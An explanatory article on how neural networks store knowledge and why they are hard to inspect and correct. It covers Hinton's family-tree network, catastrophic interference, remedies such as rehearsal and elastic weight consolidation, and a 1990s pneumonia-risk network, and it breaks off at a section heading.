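# Why trained neural networks are hard to read and costly to change

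## How a neural network learns and where it keeps its knowledge

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing them through many simple, connected elements. Programmers choose the elements and how they connect, but nobody writes the network's rules by hand. An automatic procedure called training then adjusts a number on every connection until the network produces the right outputs for a set of examples. Such networks recognise faces, read text aloud and, in their largest form, write essays and computer code.

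Whatever a network has learned is stored in those numbers. Networks are hard to inspect because a person usually cannot tell what any one number stands for. They are also hard to change because each number helps to produce many different answers, so a change that fixes one answer can spoil another. Yet people often need to do both. A hospital may want to check a network before trusting it with patients, and a company may have to correct an error in one or delete somebody's data from it. A common view is that only repeating the whole training will fully correct the error or remove the data. How far that is true depends on how networks store what they learn, which is easiest to see in a very small network from 1986.

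### Units, weights and activations

Researchers call the elements of a network units. While the network works on a particular input, each unit takes a value, its activation. Every connection carries a number of its own, the weight. The influence of one unit on another, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains, is the first unit's activation times the weight between them, so an activation of 1 passing through a weight of 0.02 contributes 0.02. A negative weight pushes the receiving unit down. The receiving unit adds up everything that arrives and puts the total through a fixed curve to get its own activation. Many networks of the 1980s used an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1:

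x = sum of (weight × activation of the sending unit)

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Units are usually arranged in layers. The input units hold a description of the question, and the output units hold the answer. Between them there may be hidden units, whose role is determined by training rather than by the designer. The number of weights grows quickly with the number of units. Connecting every unit in one layer of 100 to every unit in another layer of 100 takes 10,000 weights.

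A network's weights persist after an input is gone, but its activations do not. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, compared the weights to the program in an ordinary computer because they determine what the network computes and hold what it has learned.

### Training by gradient descent

Training starts from small random weights, so the first answers are nonsense. The programmer measures how bad they are with a single number, the error. In the classic version this is half the sum of the squared differences between the actual outputs y and the desired outputs d, over all the examples:

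E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

Then comes a question about each weight separately: if this weight went up slightly, how fast would the error rise or fall? That rate is the derivative of the error with respect to the weight, and the full list of rates is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its own rate,

Δw = −ε × ∂E/∂w,

where ε is a small number that sets the size of the step. Then the program measures the error again and repeats.

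Hidden units make this harder, because nobody supplies a desired value for them. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, *Nature*, 1986) described the solution that was widely adopted, back-propagation. David Parker and Yann Le Cun had found variants independently. The program first runs the input forward to get an answer. It then calculates each output unit's error signal by multiplying the difference y − d by the slope of the S-curve at that point, which is y(1 − y). The derivative for any weight is the error signal of the unit it leads to, times the activation of the unit it comes from. To get a hidden unit's error signal, the program adds up the error signals of all the units it feeds, each multiplied by the weight in between, and then multiplies the sum by the hidden unit's own slope. It repeats this calculation for each layer below, down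 to the input.

When a network trains on one example, any weight that leaves an active unit can change, even if it also helps produce other answers, and nothing in the formula protects those answers. Rumelhart and colleagues added up the derivatives over all their examples before changing any weight, so each step was a compromise among everything the network had to learn. Training the network later on a single new fact involves no such compromise.

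### The family-tree network

The best-known small example is a network that learned about relatives. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes it in most detail. Geoffrey Hinton, then at Carnegie-Mellon University, drew two family trees of the same shape, one of twelve English people and one of twelve Italians. With twelve relations, such as father, niece and aunt, he could express everything in the trees as 104 facts of the form "Colin has-aunt Jennifer". The network had to produce the third term of a fact when given the first two.

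The network had one input unit for each of the 24 people and each of the 12 relations. The 24 person units fed a group of six hidden units, and the 12 relation units fed another six. These twelve fed a central layer of twelve hidden units, which fed a layer of six, which fed 24 output units, one for each person. The connections between neighbouring groups had 576 weights in total. The input contained no information about who resembled whom, since each person was represented by switching on a different unit. Hinton chose this deliberately to make the problem hard.

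He trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts, going through the set 1,500 times. By the end it got all 100 right, with activations above 0.8 on the correct output units and below 0.2 on all the others. He then tested it on the four facts he had held back. He ran the whole experiment twice, starting from different random weights. By a looser standard, with a single threshold of 0.5, one network got all four right and the other got three. The test was tiny but hard, because during training the person in each question had never appeared with the right answer and had appeared with wrong ones. A method that relied on direct links between people would have done badly.

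To see how the network did this, Hinton looked at the 24 weights running into each of the six hidden units for people. The first unit separated English from Italian. Another tracked which generation a person belonged to, with the middle generation at an intermediate activation, and another tracked which branch of the family. Nobody had given the network these categories. None of the six units tracked sex, which surprised him at first. He reasoned that the relation word already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is a woman), and one of the six hidden units for relations carried only that information.

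So neural networks are not inevitably opaque. Conditions were unusually favourable here, though. Hinton had drawn the trees himself and knew which categories to look for, and every input unit had a name. He also shrank each weight by 0.2 per cent after every update, a technique called weight decay. This made the weights easier to read because only those that kept reducing the error stayed large. Without weight decay, the network needed only 573 passes to reach negligible error. Even with these advantages, he named only three of the six person units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, nevertheless counts this paper among the forerunners of the field.

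### Many facts in the same weights

None of those 576 weights is reserved for the fact that Jennifer is Colin's aunt. The hidden units describe Colin by his nationality, generation and branch of the family, along with whatever the unnamed units pick up, and the weights from those units to the next layer are shared by everyone with the same properties.

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, gave the general definition of a distributed representation, in which each thing is a pattern of activation over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. A local representation instead gives each thing its own unit. An inactive pattern does not exist anywhere in the network, but the weights allow the network to recreate it. Because each weight helps to recreate many patterns, a particular item has no identifiable location.

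This arrangement is attractive because it generalises without any extra mechanism. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing weights on the units that are active for chimpanzees. Gorillas activate a similar pattern of units, so the same change also raises the network's estimate that gorillas like onions. If gibbons and orangutans later turn out to dislike onions, further training shifts the onion knowledge from the units that all apes share to the ones that distinguish chimpanzees.

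A large number of very small weight changes add up for the intended pattern and mostly cancel out for unrelated items. They don't cancel in this way for similar items, so what the network learns about one spreads to the others. Researchers call this spread interference when it is unwelcome, but it is the same effect that produced the gorilla guess. Giving every item a pattern that doesn't overlap with the rest (an orthogonal pattern) eliminates interference, but then nothing learned about chimpanzees carries over to gorillas. The family-tree network showed slight interference on all four test questions, where it also tended to switch on the matching person in the other family.

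One should not generally expect a network's units to be as tidy as Hinton's. NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1987, learned to pronounce written English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* reports that it came to represent vowels and consonants as different patterns across all its hidden units, with no single unit for either category. A person examining the units one at a time would have missed this distinction. The search becomes harder still when a network has more such patterns than units, which researchers call superposition. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that networks with different random starting weights often end up sorting their inputs in similar ways, even when their individual weights look nothing alike. This suggests that patterns of activation are a better place to look for meaning than single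 weights.

### A rule that a person can find and delete

Connectionism, the research movement behind these networks, developed in opposition to an older approach that stored knowledge as symbols and explicit rules. That approach succeeded commercially in expert systems, programs that held a specialist's knowledge as a list of if-then rules. The standard example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, medical experts could easily examine and criticise individual rules. Another program, TEIRESIAS, let an expert add or modify rules during a session, as *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1979) describes. In a system like this, "Colin has-aunt Jennifer" would be a line of text that anyone could find and delete without changing any other line.

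The contrast with rule-based systems is real but easy to exaggerate. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* criticises MYCIN's rules for leaving out the understanding of disease used to write them, so that a doctor could read a rule without learning why it held. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, observed that adding a rule for every failure works well at first, but that each new rule eventually becomes likely to interact with the others in unexpected ways. Someone editing a large rule system can always find the line to delete, but it is harder to be sure that deleting it will have only the intended effect.

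### Minsky's two claims

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, published a famous critique of networks without hidden layers with Seymour Papert in 1969. His 1990 essay was more conciliatory. He wanted systems that combined networks with symbols, and he listed what each approach lacked. The most serious limitation of networks was what he called the Problem of Opacity, meaning that the knowledge in a network's weights is "not accessible outside that net". He expected this to get worse as representations became more distributed. He suspected that even the human brain had never solved the problem, and that parts of the brain rely on rough models of what other parts do, built mostly from the outside.

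Minsky's claim depends on what "accessible" means. Researchers can inspect every weight, and Barez and colleagues point out that the inner states of an artificial network are far easier to observe and alter than those of a brain. Researchers still lack a full translation into human terms, though. Hinton had managed a partial one four years before Minsky wrote, so the claim is too strong as a universal statement. But knowing that one unit tracks generation and another tracks nationality isn't enough to identify Colin's aunts without running the network.

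Minsky also claimed that a trained network can do only what it has learned to do, and that making it do something else would in general require "a complete change in the matrix of connection coefficients". An ordinary computer is easier to repurpose because its memory cells are much more interchangeable. His examples were large changes, such as recognising a different class of patterns, not the correction of a single fact. The fact that a network's parts depend on one another only partly justifies extending his claim to such corrections, as the smallest possible example shows.

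### Two weights and two facts

A network with two input units, one output unit and no activation function outputs the sum of each input times its weight. With weights w = (1, −0.75), the input (1, 0) gives 1, and the input (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. These two answers are the network's facts in this example. Suppose the first is wrong and should be 0.

Only the first weight affects the first answer, so the smallest step that fixes it is (−1, 0). The simplest form of ordinary training takes the same step. It changes each weight by the error times the activation of its input unit, times a learning rate. The error here is −1 and the activations are 1 and 0, so a learning rate of 1 gives (−1, 0). The new weights are (0, −0.75). The first answer is now 0, as intended, but the second has also changed, from 0 to −0.6.

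The damage to the second answer depends on how much the two inputs overlap. The dot product measures this overlap by multiplying the inputs entry by entry and adding the results, which here gives 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Because the first input has length 1, the second answer moves by the intended change times the overlap. Orthogonal patterns, as in the earlier case, have no overlap, so there is no damage.

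A better step is (−1, 0.75), which also brings the first answer to 0 but changes the second by −0.6 + 0.6 = 0. The stretched version of Minsky's claim therefore fails here, because one fact can change without affecting the other. However, the number 0.75 comes from solving −1 × 0.6 + b × 0.8 = 0, and that equation contains the second input. Someone who had only the weights and the fact to be corrected could not have written it.

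The careful step protects only the answers someone has listed, so it can still change others. For the input (0, 1), it changes the output from −0.75 to 0, while the crude step leaves the output at −0.75.

A longer list of protected facts can make a correction impossible. Each step in a network like this can adjust every weight separately, but each protected fact adds an equation that the adjustments must satisfy. With two weights, a step can correct one fact and preserve a second. If the output for the third input must also be preserved, the second weight can't change. Preserving the second fact then means the first weight can't change either, so no correction is possible. The same thing happens in a network with a million weights once the protected facts rule out every independent direction in which the weights could move.

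Sparing answers gets harder well before that point. If the second input had been (0.96, 0.28), much closer to the first, the sparing step would have been about (−1, 3.43), nearly three times as long as (−1, 0.75). A longer step tends to cause larger changes in every answer that is not on the list.

Real networks are easier to change in some ways, because they have far more weights and an answer usually only has to fall on the right side of a cutoff. They are also nonlinear, so the equations hold only approximately, and only for small steps. But real networks hold many more facts, and training gives similar things similar patterns, so a step that spares the old facts has to be longer. In the family-tree network, each output unit receives input from only six hidden units. The unit for Jennifer therefore has only six weights and one adjustable threshold to make it correctly on or off for every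 question about both families. In 1989, researchers trained a small network on new facts without repeating the old ones, and it lost the old ones almost at once. This effect became known as catastrophic interference.

### From 576 weights to billions

The networks that most people now use are language models. A language model takes text, cut into words and pieces of words called tokens, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its error is low when it gave a high probability to the token that came next. To write, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

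Nearly all the well-known models use a design called the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017. It keeps a long list of activations for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer has two main parts. Attention lets a token's list take in information from earlier tokens, while a small network with its own hidden units works on each token's list separately. The layer adds the output of each part to the list and passes the result to the next layer. Large models have billions of weights, or parameters, and some have far more, but they still learn by gradient descent and back-propagation.

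Training starts with pretraining, by far the largest stage, in which the model begins with random weights and learns to predict a very large body of text. Most of what it can say about the world comes from this stage. Fine-tuning then continues from the pretrained weights on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers, to turn the text predictor into an assistant. It may shift every weight slightly, but it leaves most of the earlier learning usable and costs far less than starting again. This counts against Minsky's second claim, even in the form he intended, because the model learns to do something new while most of its weights barely change.

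Minsky also thought that homogeneous networks with distributed representations might work well up to a point but "should eventually start to fail" on larger problems. He reasoned from their opacity. If a network never forms distinct parts, it is hard to give credit to the part that led to a success, and there are no pieces from which to build new ideas. He expected failure unless some opposing mechanism pushed the network towards simpler and more localised knowledge, and he allowed that the breaking point might lie beyond any size that people needed.

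Minsky's prediction has not come true so far. Barez and colleagues describe AI systems' abilities as improving exponentially while methods for understanding the systems lag behind. Minsky's worry about opacity has therefore held up rather well, which is odd given that he derived one of the two claims from the other. His first hedge makes the prediction hard to reject entirely, because a transformer's designers gave it attention and layers rather than a featureless mass of connections. Researchers have also extracted recognisable concepts from models with billions of weights. Training itself may supply some of the localisation that Minsky thought a large network would need, though this is a guess about why large models work.

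### Adding, correcting and removing

Changing a network's knowledge can mean three different things, and a method that works well for one can be useless for another. The family-tree network is small enough that we can see why.

Adding a fact means teaching the network something it had no answer for, such as that Colin has married. Its old answers should stay the same, and it should also give the answers that follow from the new fact, for example, that Colin's parents now have a daughter-in-law. Some spread to similar cases is welcome here, as in the gorilla example.

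Correcting a network means replacing an old answer with a new one. If Jennifer was never Colin's aunt, then Colin is not her nephew either, although the network learned that as a separate fact. In the two-weight example, the only aim was to keep every other answer the same. A real correction has to change some of the other answers and keep the rest the same, and somebody has to know which ones should change.

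Removing a fact, unlike correcting it, supplies no new answer. The usual standard is that the network should end up as if it had never trained on the fact, but a network that meets this standard may still give the answer. Hinton's two networks never trained on the four facts he held back, yet between them they answered seven of the eight questions correctly, because the other hundred facts implied the answers. Such a network could satisfy a person who wants the influence of certain data gone, but not one who wants the answer never to come out. The second person would also have to remove the facts that imply the answer, or else train the network to give a different one, which amounts to correcting the fact.

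## The addition network of 1989: new facts erased old ones

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen wanted to know whether back-propagation networks could model human memory, and in 1989 they published a study of one they had taught to add. Most researchers at the time trained a network on all its examples together, as Hinton had done with the family trees. McCloskey and Cohen thought this was unrealistic because children learn easy sums before harder ones, so they taught their network one set of sums and then another.

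The network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, with 2,600 weights between them. Twelve input units stood for each of the two numbers in a sum, and the other four stood for the operation (plus, minus, times or divide). Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) rebuilt the network in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* and described its number code. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units, so 1 and 2 shared two units, 1 and 3 shared one, and 1 and 4 shared none. The output units used the same code for the two digits of the answer. An answer counted as correct if the output was closer to the pattern for the right number than to any other number's pattern.

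McCloskey and Cohen began with 17 "ones" sums, which run from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. After about 35 passes through the set, every output unit was within 0.1 of its target. They then switched to 17 "twos" sums, such as 2 + 5 and 7 + 2, and stopped training on the ones. As the network learned the twos, they kept testing it on the ones without letting it learn from the tests. After one pass through the twos, the share of correct answers on the ones had fallen from 100 to 57 per cent, and after two passes to 30 per cent. It was down to 20 per cent within five passes and to 1 per cent after five more. By pass 15 the network could not answer any of the ones. (Two sums, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, belong to both sets, so the count presumably leaves them out.)

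Hetherington and Seidenberg saw a similar collapse with two sets of 16 sums that had none in common. Averaged over five runs, the number of ones sums the network got right dropped from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos sums, and to 2.8 after five passes.

The network forgot old facts because of the order of training, not because it lacked capacity. When McCloskey and Cohen drew problems at random from the whole range, the same network learned to add every pair of digits from 1 to 9. It also learned to multiply them.

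### People forget more gradually

To compare networks with people, McCloskey and Cohen turned to an experiment that Barnes and Underwood published in 1959. Participants learned a list of pairs, each a nonsense syllable with an adjective, such as "dax" with "regal". They then learned a second list that paired the same syllables with different adjectives. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network the same kind of task, with extra input units to indicate which list a question was about.

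*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) compares the two results. People forgot the first list gradually and could still recall more than half of it once their learning of the second list had levelled off. The network lost almost all of the first list before it got any of the second list right. McCloskey and Cohen tried different numbers of hidden units, different learning rates, longer training on the first list and freezing some of the weights. None of these changes solved the problem, which they named catastrophic interference.

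Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found much the same problem outside arithmetic, in networks that studied items one after another and then had to recognise them. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. People get better at telling studied items from unfamiliar ones as they learn more, but the networks did not improve steadily, and some got worse.

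### Why the ones disappeared

Suppose the network has learned 3 + 1 and is then trained on 3 + 2. The new sum switches on seven input units, three for each number and one for the plus sign. Six of them are also on for 3 + 1, so the hidden units respond to the two sums in nearly the same way, and the output probably starts close to 4. Since the answer should be 5, back-propagation changes the weights leaving the active units. Most of those weights also help produce the answer 4 for 3 + 1, so the change moves the output for 3 + 1 closer to 5 as well.

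In mixed training this damage doesn't last. The sum 3 + 1 soon comes up again, and its error moves the weights part of the way back. After many rounds the weights settle where both sums come out right. In the second phase of the 1989 experiment, the error covered only the twos, so nothing moved the weights back towards the right answers for the ones. Weights that got the twos right and the ones wrong had just as low an error as weights that got everything right.

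Researchers had known that new learning would disturb old learning, but they had expected the effect to be mild. Hinton and colleagues expected small weight changes to mostly cancel out, but *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) points out that this was wrong. Robert French reported at a 1993 workshop, which he summarised in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, that forgetting is worst when the hidden patterns overlap heavily and the network's current output is far from the new target. Two sums that differ by one digit come close to meeting both conditions, and a syllable that must be paired with a different adjective comes closer.

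Any system that learns has to take in new information without destroying what it has already learned, a problem researchers call the stability-plasticity dilemma. A lookup table is perfectly stable because each new entry goes in its own place, but it cannot answer a question that nobody has entered. A network can, because it stores what it learns in shared weights, but this sharing also causes it to forget. The proposed remedies all sacrifice something for stability, and they differ mainly in what they give up.

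### Forgotten answers can come back quickly

A network that gets a sum wrong may still retain something from its earlier training on it. In the nineteenth century the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his memory of a list by how much faster he could relearn it than learn it the first time. Hetherington and Seidenberg applied this measure, called savings, to the addition network. They trained it for 40 passes on the ones and then 40 on the twos, after which it got 12.5 per cent of the ones right. Then they trained it on the ones again, mixed with new "threes" sums. It got 86.3 per cent of the ones right after three passes and 97.5 per cent after five.

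This fast recovery is weak evidence that the network remembered the ones, because it did about as well on the threes over those first five passes. But over the first 25 passes taken together, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. A control network that started with both sets from scratch learned them equally easily, so the original network had kept some trace of the ones.

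A network that pronounced 2,897 one-syllable words provided a clearer case. Twenty rounds of training on "pint" made the network worse at "tint", which has the same spelling pattern but a different vowel sound. Two rounds on "tint" then brought its error on that word below its level before the "pint" training.

Relearning is not always this quick. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, taught eleven associations and then a twelfth to a small network with eight units in each of its three layers. Relearning one of the original eleven then took 330 training cycles on average. French stopped any run that reached 500 cycles, so the true average may be higher. When a network no longer gives an answer it had learned, testing its answers therefore cannot show whether it has kept most of what it needs to produce that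 answer or very little.

### Mixing old examples back in

The simplest remedy is rehearsal, which means still training on some old examples alongside the new ones. Hetherington and Seidenberg argued that McCloskey and Cohen's strict blocks were as unrealistic as training on everything at once, since a child's page of new sums usually includes some old ones. They trained the addition network in five stages of ten passes each, with 13 sums in each set. The first stage contained only ones. Later stages added the twos, threes, fours and fives in turn, while the share of older sums shrank, and the last stage contained no ones at all. They then extended that stage, and the network still got 91 per cent of the ones right 35 passes and 2,730 other sums after it had last trained on them.

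It is a little surprising that the ones facts survived so long without rehearsal. Perhaps the network's weights by then suited addition in general, so training on further sums no longer changed them much.

Rehearsal restores the influence of old examples, which sequential training removes, but somebody has to keep those examples and spend computing time on them. Rehearsing only some of them may be enough. According to UCI News' *Solving algorithm amnesia reveals clues to how we learn* (2022), researchers at the University of California, Irvine found that a network could avoid forgetting by rehearsing a much smaller subset of old items, mainly ones similar to the new material. This fits the explanation above, because new training is most likely to damage similar items.

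In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed a method for when the old examples are no longer available. Random inputs are fed to the trained network, its outputs are recorded, and these input-output pairs are mixed with the new examples. The pairs are mostly meaningless as facts, but they sample the network's current behavior, so training on them limits how much that behavior changes. They protect old knowledge less well than the real examples do.

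Van de Ven and colleagues report that in industry, training a finished network only on new data does not work, and continuing to train it on old and new data together often gives unsatisfactory results. Companies therefore tend to retrain from scratch at intervals, despite the cost. This practice fits the common view that a real change needs full retraining, but does not show that the view is correct. In the small networks of 1989, mixing old and new data was enough. The difference may arise because long sequences of training can also leave a network less able to learn anything new, which mixing in old data does not obviously prevent.

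### Reducing the overlap

French's 1991 paper went after the overlap itself. He measured it by taking the smaller of two activations at each hidden unit and averaging over the units. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), this gives (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.3. To lower it, he made each pattern depend on a few very active units, a method he called activation sharpening. On each training step, the program picks the k most active hidden units and adjusts all the activations:

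A_new = A_old + α(1 − A_old) for the k chosen units

A_new = A_old − αA_old for the others

With French's setting of α = 0.2, a chosen unit at 0.8 rises to 0.84 and another unit at 0.3 falls to 0.24. The program back-propagates these differences as errors to the weights below, so the network gradually learns to produce sharper patterns by itself. Training hardly changes the outgoing weights of an almost inactive unit, so new learning mostly affects old items that rely on the same few active units.

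In the eight-unit network, sharpening one unit cut the relearning time from 330 cycles to 81, and sharpening two cut it to 53. With three, relearning took 175 cycles, and with four there was almost no benefit. French suggested sharpening the fewest units that allow enough distinct patterns for all the items. One active unit out of eight allows only 8 patterns, too few for eleven associations, while two allow 28. This rule therefore gives two, the number that worked best, but a result from one small network is weak evidence for it.

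French reported at the workshop that activation sharpening also worked poorly on large sets of items, because few sharp patterns are available. He had also expected it to harm generalisation, which depends on overlap. But in simulations by Stephan Lewandowsky, another speaker at the workshop, activation sharpening reduced interference without harming generalisation, whereas methods that narrowed the range of inputs to which each hidden unit responded did harm it. The trade-off between reducing interference and preserving generalisation is therefore less strict than French had thought, at least in networks of this size.

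### Starting from a network that knows the domain

McCloskey and Cohen's network started learning the ones facts from random weights, whereas a person who learns a list of words already knows a language. Phil Hetherington reported at the same workshop that interference virtually disappeared when he first trained a network on many items of the same kind as those it would later learn in sequence. This happened because the earlier training made the network's patterns for the new items overlap less with one another.

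Hetherington measured forgetting by savings, so the result means that old items were quick to relearn, which is a weaker claim than that the network still answered correctly. The method also depends on the domain having regularities. Prior training on English spelling helps with a new English word because the word mostly follows patterns the network has already learned. It should help much less with arbitrary pairs, or with a fact that contradicts an old one. The method also requires a large amount of training before the network starts on the target material. Language models already get such training in pretraining, which is probably part of why fine-tuning leaves most of their abilities usable.

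### Two memory systems

McClelland and colleagues doubted that a single network should be expected to both learn quickly and keep its old knowledge. They illustrated this with a network that David Rumelhart had trained on simple facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin is a bird and can fly. After 500 passes through the facts, they taught it about penguins, which are birds that swim but do not fly.

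When they trained it on the penguin facts alone, it learned them fast but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about birds suffered most, while those about fish improved slightly, since a fish can do everything a penguin can. When they mixed the penguin facts in with all the old ones, the network took far longer to learn them but showed hardly any interference, because it had time to adjust its patterns for other animals to accommodate a bird that swims.

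They proposed that the brain gets both benefits by dividing the work. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores a new experience quickly. It then reactivates the memory many times, and each time the connections in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, change a little. The neocortex therefore learns new experiences interleaved with older ones. The theory explains why people with damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas struggle to form new memories and also lose recent ones, in severe cases going back 15 years or more, while their oldest memories seem intact. Recordings from rats lend the theory some support by showing that groups of hippocampal cells that fire together while a rat explores a place tend to fire together again when it sleeps afterwards.

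French and others built pairs of networks on this plan in 1997, with one for new items and one for long-term storage, and these forgot gradually, much as people do. The design still requires rehearsal, for which the second system supplies the examples. It also needs an extra store, and the main network absorbs new knowledge slowly. Until it has done so, the whole system depends on the fast store to answer questions about that knowledge.

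### Protecting the important weights

A group at DeepMind tried to do without old examples altogether. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation, which makes it costly to move the weights that matter most to an old task. Large networks have many different settings of the weights that perform equally well. Some setting that suits the new task B should therefore lie close to the one that training found for the old task A. To look for it, the program minimises

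L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

Here L_B is the error on task B alone, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,i is its value at the end of training on task A. The sum runs over all the weights. Each term acts like a spring with stiffness set by F_i, pulling a weight back towards its old value. λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one.

The stiffness comes from the Fisher information. Near the minimum of task A's error, this equals the second derivative of the error with respect to the weight, which measures how sharply the error curves upwards when that weight moves. Estimating it takes little compute because it needs only first derivatives, which back-propagation already supplies.

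Kirkpatrick and colleagues justified the penalty with Bayes' rule. If the data for the two tasks are independent, then

log p(θ | A and B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

The first term on the right is minus the error on task B, and the last does not depend on the weights. The middle term contains all the information from task A about the weights. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network, so the method replaces it with the logarithm of a bell curve centred on the old weights, with a separate width for each weight. That logarithm is a negative squared distance, which gives the penalty in the formula.

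They tested the method on images of handwritten digits, making each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a different fixed order. Ordinary training on a second task quickly ruined performance on the first. Holding all the weights equally close to their old values preserved much more of the first task, but the network could not learn the second properly, an example of the stability-plasticity dilemma. When the more important weights were held more tightly, the network learned many tasks in sequence, and its error grew only modestly.

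A harder test used ten Atari video games, each scored from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, for a maximum total of 10. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, because the network never kept more than one game at a time. With elastic weight consolidation it learned to play several, although it fell short of what ten separate networks achieved. The improvement was not due to the penalty alone, because the network also had other aids, including a short-term store of recent play and a small number of reserved weights for each game.

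Ten separate networks would not interfere with one another, but they could not share anything they learned, and somebody would have to know which network to use for each question. Choosing the right one is easy with video games but much harder with a stream of questions about the world.

Elastic weight consolidation needs no old examples during the new training, but it stores two extra numbers for every weight, and someone has to estimate the F values while task A's data are still available. It also penalizes changes to each weight separately. In the two-weight example, the harmless correction moved both weights so that their effects on the old answer cancelled out. Elastic weight consolidation would never produce that correction, because it would leave the second weight where it was.

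### Forgetting in language models

Language models start with the advantage that Hetherington identified, but they still forget. How much they forget depends on the fine-tuning method as well as on what they learn. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers it is given. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

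Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, using large language models and models that control robots. Both methods reached similar performance on the new task, but reinforcement learning preserved earlier knowledge and abilities significantly better. The amount of forgetting depended on how far fine-tuning had shifted the model's outputs on the new task. They measured this shift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. One common form is

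KL = Σ p_new(y) × ln( p_new(y) / p_old(y) )

where y runs over the possible outputs.

An invented example shows why the two methods can differ. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one wording 30 per cent of the time, correctly in a second wording 1 per cent of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Supervised fine-tuning on the second wording, run to completion, raises that wording's probability from 1 to 100 per cent, a divergence from the original model of ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. A model that drops the wrong answers and keeps the two correct wordings in their old proportions is also always right, but its divergence is only ln(1/0.31), or about 1.2, the lowest possible for a model that is always right. Reinforcement learning tends towards such solutions because it works on answers the model already gives, and Shenfeld and colleagues support this with a theoretical argument and experiments.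 Supervised fine-tuning has no such tendency and can end up arbitrarily far from the original model.

Elastic weight consolidation is meant to limit forgetting by keeping important weights near their old values. The finding of Shenfeld and colleagues suggests monitoring the model's behaviour instead. A developer can calculate the divergence using only examples of the new task, without the old training data that rehearsal requires.

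The result is more useful for teaching skills than for teaching facts. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the model produces at least occasionally. A model that has never encountered the name of Colin's wife is unlikely to produce it, so there is no correct answer to reward. Somebody has to supply the name, and because the model gave it almost no probability, its probabilities for answers to that question must change a lot before it gives the name reliably.

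## The pneumonia network that was judged too risky to use

Sometimes people cannot correct a network because they do not know what it has got wrong. Researchers in Pittsburgh faced this problem in the mid-1990s, when they trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. They hoped doctors could use the predictions to treat low-risk patients at home and admit the others to hospital. The neural network was the most accurate model, but the researchers decided it was too risky to use on real patients. Rich Caruana had helped to train it as a graduate student, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains the decision.

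### The patients and the scores

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the larger of the project's two sets of records, covering 14,199 patients admitted to 78 American hospitals. About 11 per cent of them died. Each record listed 46 findings, such as age, asthma and breathing rate. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on data from 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Their network had 63 input units (some findings appeared both as an exact number and as a range), eight hidden units and about 600 weights.

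*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used the smaller set of 2,287 patients, which included people treated at home. Its models predicted any "dire outcome", meaning death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for an emergency such as respiratory failure.

The researchers compared models on this set by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Caruana and colleagues report that on one dataset the network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each finding a single weight. These figures match the results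 for the smaller set, 0.863 and 0.774.

That comparison exaggerates the network's advantage. Logistic regression scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients but did worse when trained on all 1,601, perhaps because of how the researchers chose its variables. A program that learned if-then rules scored 0.851, not significantly lower than the network's score. On the larger set, the network beat logistic regression by only about 0.02.

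### Why asthma seemed to lower the risk

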